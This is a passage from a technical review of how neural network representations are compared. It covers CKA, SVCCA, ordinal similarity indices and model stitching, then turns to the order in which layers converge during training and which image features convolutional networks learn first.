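CCA and CKA give opposite results on the same data, and both calculations are correct. Which is more useful depends on whether the low-variance components matter to the network. The SVCCA projection experiment suggests that many don't. However, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt deleted low-variance components from a representation and found that CKA barely changed, even when the deletion significantly reduced the accuracy of probes (cited in Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022, *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep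 Learning*). A high CKA therefore doesn't guarantee that two layers hold the same information about the classes.

One simple safeguard is to report how much of the variance the first component explains. As this share approaches 100%, CKA comes to compare only the two first components. Nguyen and colleagues also removed the first component and recalculated CKA, which greatly changed their results for large networks.

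### Outliers and manipulation

A few images can supply most of a layer's variance, so CKA can depend on a few images. Davari and colleagues worked out how far this goes. They took a representation X, made a copy, and moved some of the images in the copy a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

[ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [‖mean of S‖² / mean of ‖x‖²] × √D.

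S is the set of images that stayed in place, and ρ is their share of all the images. The basic theorem applies when ρ is at most half. D is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², which estimates how many dimensions the representation effectively uses.

Moving one image away from the rest has the same effect on CKA as moving all the others away from it, so the formula also covers a single outlier. With 10,000 images, ρ/(1 − ρ) is about 0.0001. If the outlier originally had a typical size and D is 100, CKA falls towards 0.0001 × 1 × 10 = 0.001, even though the other 9,999 images have not moved.

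The effect also appeared in real activations. Davari and colleagues recorded the last hidden layer's activations for 10,000 training images in a nine-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They moved all the activations of one class in a direction that didn't cross the boundaries between classes. CKA quickly dropped to almost zero, while a single linear classifier still classified both versions with more than 90% accuracy. Moving the activations of one image had a similar effect, but they had to move much farther.

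Researchers often display the CKA between all pairs of layers as a heatmap. Davari and colleagues also trained networks to produce whatever heatmap they wanted, by adding a target heatmap to the training objective along with a penalty for changing the network's outputs. The original network had an accuracy of 85.9%. They made all its layers look highly similar at an accuracy of 85.5%, and all its layers look dissimilar at 85.4%. They also used pictures of a Christmas tree and a carrot as targets, and gave wide ResNet-34s nearly the same heatmap as a narrow one, with accuracy changing by no more than about 0.6 percentage points.

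These experiments show that accuracy doesn't determine a network's CKA heatmap, but not that heatmaps from ordinary training are misleading, since ordinary training doesn't optimize the heatmap to match a chosen image. Davari and colleagues acknowledge that some of the problematic changes may not arise in many applications. Outliers do arise without manipulation, though. Large networks can have a few "dominant datapoints" whose activations are big enough to control the score.

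High scores can mislead as well. In the same study, early layers had relatively high CKA across a network trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, one trained on random labels, and an untrained one. Yet their filters looked very different, and probes showed that their features were not equally useful. CKA comparisons, like probes, therefore need an untrained network as a baseline.

Ordinal scores are a recent way to limit the effect of outliers. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade et al., 2026) proposes the Triplet Similarity Index (TSI), which is the share of image triplets for which two layers agree on whether the first image is closer to the second or to the third. Unrelated layers score about 0.5, whatever their width. An outlier can affect only the triplets that contain it. With 20 outliers among 1,000 images, about 94% of triplets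 contain none, so two layers that otherwise match must score at least 0.94.

Soares and colleagues tested similarity indices on 10,000 CIFAR-10 representations from a vision transformer, shifting 2% of them at random. As the shifts grew, CKA fell almost to zero, SVCCA and PWCCA declined noticeably, and TSI stayed high. TSI also takes little computation to estimate, because about 18,400 random triplets are enough to come within 0.01 of the true value with 95% probability, regardless of the number of images.

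TSI loses some information in return. If four points lie on a line at 0, 1, 1,000 and 1,002, and the last one moves to 1,001, the gap between the last two halves. TSI stays at 1 because each point's neighbours are still in the same order of distance. The paper's second index, which compares distances between separate pairs of points, falls to 1/3. Ordinal scores have also had little testing. The experiments used synthetic data and transformers, so how the scores behave on convolutional classifiers is not yet known. They are also a poor choice for studying outliers.

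### High scores by chance

Two matrices of random numbers should not look similar, but ordinary CKA can give them a high score if they have many more columns than rows. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for this effect. For two independent random matrices with n images and p units each, it simplifies to

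CKA ≈ p / (p + n + 1).

With 10,000 test images, the chance level for independent units is 0.29 for a third-stage layer of the CIFAR ResNet at base width, 0.62 for a first-stage layer at base width, and 0.94 for a first-stage layer at 10× width. Units in a real network are correlated, so they behave like a smaller number of independent units and the chance level is lower. But the rise from 0.62 to 0.94 shows how widening a network could raise its scores without making its representations more alike.

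Murphy and colleagues demonstrated the problem by comparing ResNet-18, a convolutional network, with recordings of people's brain activity as they looked at the same photographs. Shuffling the recordings, so that they no longer matched the photographs, hardly lowered ordinary CKA for one type of recording and didn't lower it at all for the other. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled recordings. For correctly matched recordings, it was slightly positive for the first type and zero for the second. Soares and colleagues found the same weakness in SVCCA and PWCCA, whose scores on independent random data also depended strongly on the number of images and units.

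Debiasing removes this bias from CKA, and Nguyen and colleagues' minibatch estimator already includes the correction, so the bias did not cause the very high similarities they found between layers of large networks. Older studies that used the ordinary formula need more careful interpretation, especially where they compare networks of different widths on few images.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, offer a correction that works for any score. They shuffle the rows of Y, so that each image in X is paired with a random image in Y, and calculate the score again. After 200 shuffles they set a threshold τ that unrelated layers would exceed at most 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

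s_cal = max( (s − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0 ),

where s is the observed score and s_max is its highest possible value. If the observed CKA is 0.70 and τ is 0.62, the calibrated score is 0.08/0.38, or 0.21. For CKA, the results closely matched those of debiasing.

Depth can inflate scores too. Researchers sometimes compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two 20-layer networks have 400 pairs of layers, and two 164-layer networks have 26,896, so the deeper pair has more chances of a high score by luck. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected excess grows at most in proportion to √log M for M pairs, which makes the limit about 30% higher for the deeper pair. To correct for this, they shuffle the images in the same way for every layer, repeat the whole search, and compare the observed maximum with the maxima from the shuffled data.

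Calibration weakened some of the evidence for a claim that vision and language models become more alike as they improve. The correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes distance fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for a score based on shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the calibration may have removed a real trend. The chance level of a maximum over layers rises with the effective dimension of the representations, so the correction can be larger for some models than for others. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. When they used fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of each model, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign. Neither paper tested convolutional classifiers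 in this dispute, but the safest procedure for them is also to choose the layers before looking at the scores. Researchers who compare checkpoints of one layer have already made that choice, and the numbers of units and images stay constant.

### Same function, different score

Even a perfectly estimated score describes only the activations, which can differ between networks that compute the same function. For fully connected networks with one hidden layer, Theiss and colleagues proved that the function-preserving changes they considered can only add, duplicate or rescale features in the hidden layer, or reverse one of these steps.

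If we multiply a ReLU unit's activations by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, the network computes the same function, but the unit's contribution to the Gram matrix grows a hundredfold, so any score based on that matrix can change. This complicates Kornblith and colleagues' argument that scale is meaningful. The scales that training produces may be meaningful, but the network's function alone doesn't determine them.

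Theiss and colleagues compared a network with a fixed reference by correlating the tables of image similarities from each. Allowing more hidden units widened the range of possible correlations, up to a limit that didn't depend on what the network computed. Under certain conditions on the images, networks computing the same function could have correlations close to 1 or close to −1. The width their proof uses for these extremes grows with the square of the number of images, from 4,949 units beyond the minimum for 100 images to almost 500,000 for 1,000. Such extremes are therefore less of a concern with large test sets, although smaller shifts in correlation need far fewer units.

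The same paper also shows that, under fairly mild assumptions, the ambiguity disappears among networks that compute a given function with the smallest possible sum of squared weights. These networks all have the same table of image similarities. They contain no unused features, and each feature's influence on the table reflects its contribution to the output. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, pushes networks toward this smallest sum but doesn't guarantee that they reach it.

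### Model stitching

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. The researcher takes the lower layers of network A and the upper layers of network B, freezes both, and puts a small trainable layer between them. In convolutional networks this is usually a 1×1 convolution, which makes each new channel a weighted sum of A's channels, with the same weights at every position. The researcher then trains this layer to make the combined network classify images correctly. If the combined network is about as accurate as B, then a linear map can convert A's representation into one that B's upper layers can use.

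The changes that disturb CKA have little effect on stitching. The stitching layer can give a weight of zero to unused units, reverse any rescaling, and cancel a large shift along a direction that B doesn't use. Stitching measures a component by its effect on accuracy, whatever its variance, so a small component that matters for classification still counts.

Another option is to choose the linear map that reproduces B's activations with the smallest squared error. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) defines a similarity score from such a map. The score requires no labels or further network training, but it is the linear regression score from the worked example, so it again gives more weight to components with high variance.

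The main objection to stitching is that it can succeed even when the two networks rely on different properties of the image. Suppose that networks A and B both group images into ten tight clusters, one per class, but A recognises animals by their texture and B by their shape. A linear map can move A's clusters to the positions of B's corresponding clusters, and the combined network will be accurate. Stitching is least informative near the output, where the classes are already well separated. Testing the combined network on images in which shape and texture conflict would help to expose the difference between A and B.

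The stitching layer can also do part of the computation itself, as a powerful probe can. Keeping it linear limits this, and stitching B's upper layers to the lower layers of an untrained network gives a baseline. Poor performance after stitching is also hard to interpret, because the information may be present in a form that the stitching layer can't translate, or the stitching layer may have been trained badly. Results can differ by direction, since A's lower layers may work better with B's upper layers than B's lower layers do with A's upper layers.

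Stitching also takes a lot of computation. A complete map of two 164-layer networks would take 26,896 stitching runs, one for each pair of layers. One advantage of SVCCA, according to Raghu and colleagues, is that it doesn't require training an extra network for every comparison. With CKA, a researcher can calculate the whole map from one set of recorded activations, and then use stitching to check the few pairs of layers on which a conclusion depends.

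## In what order do the layers settle?

Similarity scores can also compare a layer partway through training with the same layer at the end. Such comparisons suggest that in convolutional networks, the layers nearest the input reach their final form early and deeper layers take longer. This pattern is called bottom-up convergence, and some training methods rely on it. The evidence for it is good if "settled" means that a layer's representation resembles its final form, but it is weaker, and sometimes suggests the opposite order, if "settled" means that the layer's weights have stopped changing or that the layer has become useful.

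### Features watched over epochs

Early evidence came from images showing what individual channels responded to. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained an eight-layer network on ImageNet for 70 epochs. For a given channel, they found the training image that activated it most strongly, set all the layer's other activations to zero, and ran the network's operations in reverse. To reverse max pooling, they recorded the position of each maximum and put the values back there. They then applied a ReLU and a transposed version of the filters, and repeated these steps down to the pixels. The result looks like a fragment of the original image and shows mainly the parts that produced the activation.

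Zeiler and Fergus made these pictures for a random selection of channels at eight points between epochs 1 and 64. The lower layers' pictures stopped changing within a few epochs, while the upper layers' pictures developed only after 40 to 50. They judged this by eye, from one image per channel, and a picture could change abruptly simply because a different image now activated the channel most strongly. They also lowered the learning rate by hand whenever the validation error stopped improving, which may have affected when the upper layers developed.

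### Checkpoints compared with the finished network

Raghu and colleagues replaced the pictures with a number. For layer l at training step t, they computed

s_l(t) = SVCCA(X_l(t), X_l(T)),

where X_l(t) is the layer's representation at that step and T is the last step. They did this for a small convolutional network and a ResNet, both trained on CIFAR-10. In both, the layers closer to the input broadly reached their final form first, although the very top layers were an exception.

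Every layer scores 1 at step T, because it is compared with itself. The curves therefore show the order in which layers approach their final representations in a particular run, but not whether those representations would stay the same if training continued. Early layers may also start closer to their final representations, since Davari and colleagues found relatively high CKA between untrained and trained early layers.

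Saini, Devineni and Papalexakis (2021), in *Subspace Clustering Based Analysis of Neural Networks*, repeated the test with a different score. They expressed each image's activations as a weighted sum of the activations of a few other images. They used the weights to build a graph linking each image to those others, and measured how similar two graphs were with CKA. In DenseNet-121, a convolutional network with many shortcuts between layers, the shallow layers again converged first on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Linear CKA on the activations themselves showed an even clearer bottom-up order, but all the layers seemed to converge sooner. The order is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of SVCCA, but how long a layer appears to take to converge depends on the score.

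The order also depends on the learning rate. Saini and colleagues started at 0.1 and multiplied the rate by 0.2 every 30 epochs. At each drop, the network's accuracy improved and its layers suddenly became more similar to their final form, especially the deep ones. They think the drop helps training escape saddle points and poor local minima. Alternatively, large steps may keep the weights fluctuating, and smaller steps let them settle. Either way, deep layers may converge late partly because the learning rate falls late.

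The pattern holds only partly in language models. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) used its own similarity score to compare checkpoints of three small Pythia models with their final versions. Only the first two layers reached their final state before training ended.

### Freeze training

If the lower layers finish early, training them to the end wastes computation. Raghu and colleagues therefore proposed freeze training, which stops updating the layers one by one, starting from the input. In a network with L layers, training stops for layer i after a fraction i/L of the total training time, so the third of ten layers is frozen at 30%. In the ResNet, they froze whole residual blocks on a similar schedule.

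The program no longer has to compute gradients for the frozen layers. With ten layers that each take the same amount of computation, the average layer trains for 55% of the run, which saves 45% of the gradient computation. Images must still pass forward through every layer. If the gradients take twice as much computation as the forward pass, a common rule of thumb, the total saving is about 30%.

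Freeze training also improved accuracy on new images in both of Raghu and colleagues' networks, averaged over ten runs. They compare it to early stopping with a different stopping point for each layer. The improvement doesn't prove that the frozen layers had reached their final form, because the layers above can adapt to whatever input they receive. In *LCA*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) froze the first layer of a 20-layer CIFAR-10 ResNet at its random initial weights, and the network performed no worse. Freezing only the last layer at its initial weights lowered the loss on both training and test images.

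Researchers still use layer freezing to save computation. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Potential of Layer Freezing for Efficient DNN Training*, also tried to avoid the forward pass through the frozen layers by storing their outputs. These outputs take a lot of space. The first residual block of ResNet-50 turns a 224×224×3 image, with one byte per value, into a 56×56×256 array with four bytes per value, which is 21.3 times as large. Training programs also often flip images at random, and flipping a stored feature map doesn't always give the map that a flipped image would have produced. Yang and colleagues compressed the outputs and stored extra copies of the channels most sensitive to flipping. This saved up to 24.4% of the training computation and 48.4% of the memory without a considerable loss of accuracy. Their results show that freezing can be practical, but don't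 test their assumption that early layers converge faster.

### Three meanings of "settled"

A layer's weights can stop changing, its representation can reach its final form, or the layer can become useful to the network. These don't have to happen at the same time.

A layer's representation can keep changing after its weights have stopped, because its input may still be changing. Leaving out the nonlinearity, a layer computes X_l = X_{l−1}W_l, where X_{l−1} is the representation below and W_l holds the layer's weights. If both change, the output changes by

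ΔX_l = ΔX_{l−1}W_l + X_{l−1}ΔW_l + ΔX_{l−1}ΔW_l.

When layer l's weights stop changing, ΔW_l is zero but the first term remains, so a deep layer's representation usually keeps changing until the layers below it have settled. Even if the weights of all the layers slowed down at the same rate, the representations could still seem to converge from the bottom up, because small changes can accumulate from layer to layer. They don't always accumulate, since some changes in a layer's input don't affect its output. That may be why the very top layers were an exception in Raghu and colleagues' networks, as the correct labels largely determine what the output should be.

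Conversely, weights can keep moving after parts of the representation have stabilised. In *Regime Change Hypothesis*, Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026) tracked which ReLU units were active (had an input above zero) on a fixed set of validation examples throughout the training of fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers. Changes in the pattern of active units died down about three times earlier than changes in the weights. They also proved that a small enough change in the weights almost never switches a unit on or off. The pattern describes the representation only coarsely, since a unit can stay active while its activation changes in size.

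Agrawal, Tendle and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Layer-Wise Weight Change*, measured the movement of the weights directly. For each layer and epoch, they computed

relative weight change = ‖w_t − w_{t−1}‖₁ / ‖w_{t−1}‖₁,

which is the sum of the absolute changes in the weights divided by the sum of their absolute values. They trained ResNet-18, VGG-19 and AlexNet for 150 epochs at a constant learning rate, using five seeds.

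The early layers generally changed less than the middle ones, but how much the last layers changed depended on the task. In ResNet-18, the last of the four groups of layers changed more than the third on CIFAR-100, about as much on CIFAR-10, and less on MNIST. In VGG-19, the last layers changed least on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that easy tasks don't need the full capacity of the last layers. They treat small changes over many epochs as a sign that a layer is close to its optimum, but a layer can also change slowly because its gradients are small.

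Measuring how much accuracy depends on each layer's training can give the opposite order from similarity scores. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) reset one layer of a trained network to its weights from an earlier checkpoint and tested the network without retraining. If accuracy is unaffected, it didn't depend on what the layer learned after that checkpoint. In VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, resetting upper layers to their initial random weights had little effect, but resetting lower layers greatly reduced accuracy. By this test, the upper layers settled first. Their representations still changed during training because the layers below them changed.

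How far a layer's weights move is also a poor guide to whether the movement matters. In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, Zhang and colleagues saw no obvious relationship between how far a layer's weights had moved and how much resetting them harmed the network.

Lan and colleagues measured how much each layer's updates lowered the loss. At every step, they multiplied the change in each weight by the gradient of the loss over the whole training set, then added up the products for each layer:

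contribution of layer l = Σ_t Σ_i (∂L/∂w_i) Δw_i.

Here i runs over the layer's weights and t over the training steps. The gradient was refined by evaluating it at several points along each step. A negative total means the layer's updates lowered the loss. In ten runs of the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the first and last layers had positive totals, so their updates increased the loss overall, while every other layer's updates lowered it.

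Different layers also tended to make their largest reductions in the loss on the same steps. These peaks coincided significantly more often than they did after Lan and colleagues randomly shifted each layer's record by a step or two. The layers therefore don't learn strictly one after another. But the peaks last only a few steps, so lower layers could still approach their final form first over many epochs.

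### Why lower layers might settle first

Chen, Yuille and Zhou (2023), in *Which Layer Is Learning Faster?*, call the faster convergence of shallow layers "layer convergence bias". They attribute it to flatter minima, meaning that the loss rises more gently around the best values of a shallow layer's weights. The gradients are therefore more stable from step to step and point more reliably toward those values, so the layer trains faster.

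Flatness speeds up training only if the learning rate is high enough to make the weights overshoot in sharper minima. Suppose the loss is L = ½aw², where w is the only weight and a larger a means a sharper minimum. The gradient is aw, so a step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηa. With η = 0.1, a flat minimum with a = 1 reduces w by only 10% per step, while a sharper one with a = 10 brings it to zero in one step. If a = 19, w overshoots zero at every step, and its magnitude again shrinks by only 10%.

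*Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) offers other possible explanations for bottom-up convergence. Shallow layers may stay close to their initial weights while deep layers move further away, or the gradients that reach the shallow layers may vanish as the loss falls. In the second case, a shallow layer would stop changing because it no longer receives a useful training signal, even if better weights exist. According to the paper, it is unclear which explanation is right. A similarity curve can't distinguish between them, since it levels off in both cases.

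Chen and colleagues also report that shallow layers tend to learn the low-frequency parts of the target function, which vary slowly as the input changes, while deep layers learn the high-frequency parts. A theoretical analysis, *Understanding Layer-wise Contributions in Deep Neural Networks through Spectral Analysis* (2021), seems to conflict with this. It predicts that a network learns high frequencies relatively faster when only its initial layers train than when only its later ones do. Both results could be right, because the prediction assumes the other layers stay fixed, whereas all the layers change together in ordinary training.

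### Depth, width, shortcuts and learning rate

There is little direct evidence on how a network's shape affects the order. Saini and colleagues varied depth and width, but they only compared the layers of trained networks with each other. The best evidence on depth comes from Zhang and colleagues' resetting experiments. The table gives test error on two datasets for ResNets of three depths. The last two columns cover all residual blocks except the first in each stage.

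| Dataset | Network | Normal training | One block reset to its initial weights (average) | All these blocks left untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 8.40% | 9.77% | 11.74% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-101 | 8.53% | 8.87% | 9.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-152 | 8.54% | 8.74% | 9.17% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 34.74% | 38.54% | 44.36% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 32.78% | 33.84% | 36.03% |
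| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 31.74% | 32.42% | 35.75% |

The training of any single block matters less in a deeper network. On ImageNet, resetting one block raised the error by 3.8 percentage points in ResNet-50 but by only 0.7 in ResNet-152. However, resetting every tolerant layer of a ResNet-152 at once gave poor results on CIFAR-10, so the blocks are not all dispensable together.

The evidence on width from resetting layers comes from fully connected networks. As Zhang and colleagues widened these networks, the layers above the first tolerated resetting better, and the effect was clearer on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

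Residual connections change which layers are sensitive to resetting. In VGG networks, which have no residual connections, the lower layers are sensitive. In ResNets, the sensitive layers are spread across the network, and each stage behaves somewhat like a small VGG network. Yet Raghu and colleagues found that representations converged broadly from the bottom up with and without residual connections. Their two networks also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of these connections.

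A single learning rate can affect layers differently. Batch normalisation cancels the overall scale of the weights before it, so a step of a given size has less effect on a layer with large weights, giving that layer a lower "effective" learning rate. In *On the Weight Dynamics of Deep Normalized Networks*, Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand (2023) proved that differences in effective rate between layers eventually disappear under any constant learning rate, but that a learning rate above a critical value makes them grow for a time. This could change the order in which layers converge, although the proof concerns the weights and not the representations.

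Momentum, which carries part of each update over into later steps, also affects whether a layer's updates raise or lower the loss. Lan and colleagues suspected that the last layer of their ResNet increased the loss because its updates lagged behind those of the other layers. When they reduced the momentum for that layer alone, its updates began to lower the loss. With a large enough reduction, the updates of neighbouring layers began to increase the loss.

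## Which image properties are learned first?

Similarity scores can show when a layer stops changing, but not what it responds to. Textbooks often describe the layers of a trained convolutional network, from input to output, as responding to edges and colours, then textures, then parts, then whole objects. Whether the network also learns the simpler features earlier in training is a separate question, and the answer depends on what counts as simple.

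### Matching channels to concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, found a way to count what channels respond to. They merged five labelled datasets into one, called Broden, which covers colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most of its labels mark individual pixels, so they show where in a picture the dog is. The method treats each channel as if its job were to find one concept:

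1. Run all the images through the network and collect the channel's activations at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the labels and mark the area M where it reaches the threshold.
4. For each concept, compare M with the labelled area L, adding up pixels over all the relevant images:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|.

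This ratio, intersection over union, is 1 if the two areas always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. A channel counts as a detector of its highest-scoring concept if the score is above 0.04. This threshold is low because two areas of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their pixels. Other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. The main result for a layer is the number of different concepts its channels detect, called its number of unique detectors.

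A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), also sorted the channels of an AlexNet by human descriptions that raters had confirmed. The network had learned to classify scenes from Places205, which has 2.4 million images of 205 kinds of place.

| Convolutional layer | Channels | With a confirmed description | Colour | Texture | Part | Object |
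|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 96 | 57 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 2 |
| Second | 256 | 126 | 45 | 53 | 0 | 22 |
| Third | 384 | 247 | 44 | 64 | 13 | 109 |
| Fourth | 384 | 258 | 19 | 72 | 17 | 127 |
| Fifth | 256 | 194 | 12 | 23 | 16 | 114 |

The remaining described channels responded to materials or whole scenes. The table supports the textbook sequence across layers, although object channels already outnumber texture channels in the third layer, and part channels are uncommon in every layer.

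Concepts also line up with single channels more than accuracy requires. When Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the fifth layer's representation, which mixes its channels, the number of unique detectors fell by 80%. But in a similar network, retraining the upper layers gave almost the same accuracy with the rotation (51.7%) as without it (51.9%).

Widening a layer produced more detectors, up to a point. Bau and colleagues replaced AlexNet's fully connected layers with average pooling and tripled the fifth layer from 256 channels to 768. Accuracy fell by about 0.5%, but the layer had many more detectors, which covered many more distinct concepts. Widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 channels added few new concepts. They suggest that either AlexNet can't separate any more concepts or scene classification doesn't need them. Zhou and colleagues also tripled the second, third and fourth layers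 and found new concepts in those layers too. They caution that counting unique detectors may favour large networks, because each extra channel is another chance to pass the threshold.

### Concepts during training

Bau and colleagues also dissected the fifth layer at successive checkpoints. Detectors of objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 steps, or about 3% of the full run. At 256 images per step, that is slightly more than one pass through the training set. Bau and colleagues found no evidence that these channels detected textures or materials first, as they would have if the textbook sequence also applied to training time.

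Individual channels did change, however. Two of them first detected roads, and later one detected cars and the other aeroplanes. Zhou and colleagues saw more of these changes when they continued training an ImageNet-trained network on scenes. Of the fifth layer's 256 channels, 139 kept their concept. Among the other 117, the old and new concepts had a similar shape in 47 cases, a similar texture in 31, and a similar colour in 18, and were similar kinds of object in 13. One channel switched from white dogs to waterfalls. Channels therefore seem to move between concepts that look alike rather than progress in a fixed order from simple to complex.

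Network Dissection can only find concepts that Broden contains. Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training*, avoided this limit with ConceptEvo, which needs no list of concepts. It represents each channel by the ten images that activate it most strongly. It first maps the channels of a fully trained base network, placing channels that share such images close together. It then positions each image so that the average position of a channel's ten images is close to the channel's own. It places a channel from any other checkpoint or network at the average position of that channel's ten images, so channels from different moments of training can be compared.

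To test the map, Park and colleagues showed groups of six channels to 260 people and asked them to pick the channels that seemed to share a concept. In each group, five channels were neighbours on the map and one was random. The area under the ROC curve, which measured how well people's choices matched the map, was 0.90 for channels from the base network and 0.86 for channels from different networks and epochs. Chance is 0.5 and perfect agreement is 1.

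Some channels did become more specialised. One in an Inception v3 network first responded to dark backgrounds, then to circles with a dark eye, and finally to heads with a dark eye, which helped the network recognise goldfinches. Another, in VGG16, switched from responding to orange circles to responding to hands. That change raised the score for "bow tie" in 92% of bow-tie images, most of which show a person wearing one. To check that such changes mattered, Park and colleagues restored the earlier activations of groups of channels. Accuracy fell most when they restored the channels whose changes they had rated most important.

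The variety of concepts also grew early. Park and colleagues used differential entropy to measure how widely the channels spread over the map. In a well-trained VGG16, the entropy rose from 1.10 at the start to 1.90 after five epochs, when the network classified about a quarter of its training images correctly. It then rose slowly to 2.06 at epoch 21 and 2.09 at epoch 207. When the learning rate was too high, the entropy fell from 1.48 to −1.80 between epochs 12 and 13, and almost all the channels in the last convolutional layer came to respond mainly to backgrounds.

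### Simple classifiers first

Other researchers ask what the whole network has learned at each point, without naming concepts. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, tested whether a network first learns what a linear classifier on the raw pixels could learn. Their measure starts from the mutual information I(F; Y), which is how much the network's predictions F reveal about the correct labels Y. They subtract what F still reveals to someone who already knows the linear classifier's predictions L:

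μ(F; L) = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L).

μ divided by I(F; Y) is the share of the network's performance that the linear classifier explains. Nakkiran and colleagues calculated this share at the step where the network first matched the linear classifier's performance. Their baseline was an equally accurate classifier that made its errors at random.

One study trained a convolutional network with four convolutional layers to tell CIFAR-10 animals from objects, a task on which a linear classifier reaches about 75%. The linear classifier explained 0.80 of the network's early performance, against 0.31 for the random baseline. As training continued, the amount the linear classifier explained levelled off without falling, so the network kept what it had learned first and added to it.

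Nakkiran and colleagues also compared an 18-layer ResNet with small convolutional networks on a harder task, separating the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five.

| Network in training | Simple classifier | Share explained | Share explained by random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four convolutional layers | Linear | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| 18-layer ResNet | 2-layer convolutional | 0.68 | 0.20 |
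| 18-layer ResNet | 4-layer convolutional | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| 18-layer ResNet | 6-layer convolutional | 0.72 | 0.40 |

(The paper's main text assigns the figures 0.80 and 0.31 to the harder task. Its appendix, followed here, is more plausible, because two unrelated classifiers that are each right 58% of the time would share only about 0.03 of their performance.)

The evidence is strongest for the first, linear phase. The advantage over the random baseline shrinks as the simple classifier gets deeper, and the phases were less distinct for the 4-layer and 6-layer networks. On the harder task, the simple classifiers were also trained to imitate the outputs of the network they were meant to explain, which tends to raise the share of its performance that they appear to explain. The best linear classifier on that task reaches only about 58% accuracy, while the ResNet exceeds 90%, so the linear phase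 accounts for about 8 of the 40 percentage points that the network gains over chance.

### Simple statistics first

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, looked for simplicity in the images instead of the classifier. They used three imitations of the CIFAR-10 training set. The crudest drew each class from a Gaussian distribution with that class's mean and covariance, so it preserved only the average colour of every pixel and how pairs of pixels vary together. The second came from generative adversarial networks, one per class. The most realistic was cifar5m, which other researchers had generated with a diffusion model.

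They then trained a ResNet-18 on each imitation, always from the same initial weights, and tested it on real CIFAR-10 images. If a network trained on an imitation is as accurate as one trained on real images, the latter has not yet benefited from anything the imitation lacks.

| Training images | Accuracy matches real training for about |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, one per class | 50 steps |
| Generative adversarial networks | 1,000 steps |
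| Diffusion model (cifar5m) | 2,000 steps |

At 128 images per step, these periods are about an eighth of an epoch, two and a half epochs and five epochs. Refinetti and colleagues saw the same pattern in a DenseNet-121, a small convolutional network called LeNet, a two-layer fully connected network and a vision transformer. They also saw it in a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, so the pattern doesn't depend on starting from random weights.

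For a single neuron that separates two classes, they could derive the order. Early in training, its weights point along m, the difference between the two class means. They then turn towards

w ∝ Σ⁻¹m,

where Σ is the covariance within the classes. This is Fisher's linear discriminant, which gives less weight to directions in which each class varies a lot. Only later do the weights respond to higher-order statistics. The derivation doesn't extend even to two-layer networks, so for convolutional networks the evidence is the experiment. That experiment compares accuracies, not hidden-layer representations.

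### Easy features can crowd out hard ones

A network may not learn a harder property well when an easier one also predicts the label. Hermann and Lampinen tested this by altering their images of coloured, textured shapes so that two properties predicted the label equally well, for instance by making every triangle red. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned one property better than the other. When colour and shape both predicted the label, probes read colour almost perfectly from the trained AlexNet but shape much less well. In two of its layers, shape was even harder to read than before training. When the two properties were shape and texture, probes read shape better. The ranking of colour, shape and texture matched how easily probes could read them from an untrained network.

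A second experiment included cases where the easy feature was less reliable than the hard one. The inputs were strings of 32 binary digits, not images. The first 16 digits carried the easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other 16 carried the hard one, which requires an exclusive-or (XOR) computation that a linear layer can't do. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, while the easy feature's match rate varied from 50% to 100%. In some cases the networks suppressed the hard feature even though it was the better predictor.

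Both experiments describe networks at the end of training, so they show which features the networks rely on but not when each one forms. The results suggest why the order of learning could have lasting effects. Once an easy feature has reduced the loss, less loss remains for a hard feature to reduce.

### When a concept gets a direction of its own

A network can separate cubes from spheres without having a general representation of shape. It might use one direction in its representation space for red objects and another for blue ones. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, measure how far the two directions agree. They take the average representation of each class, subtract the red sphere from the red cube to get u_red, and do the same for blue. Abstraction is the cosine of the angle between these vectors:

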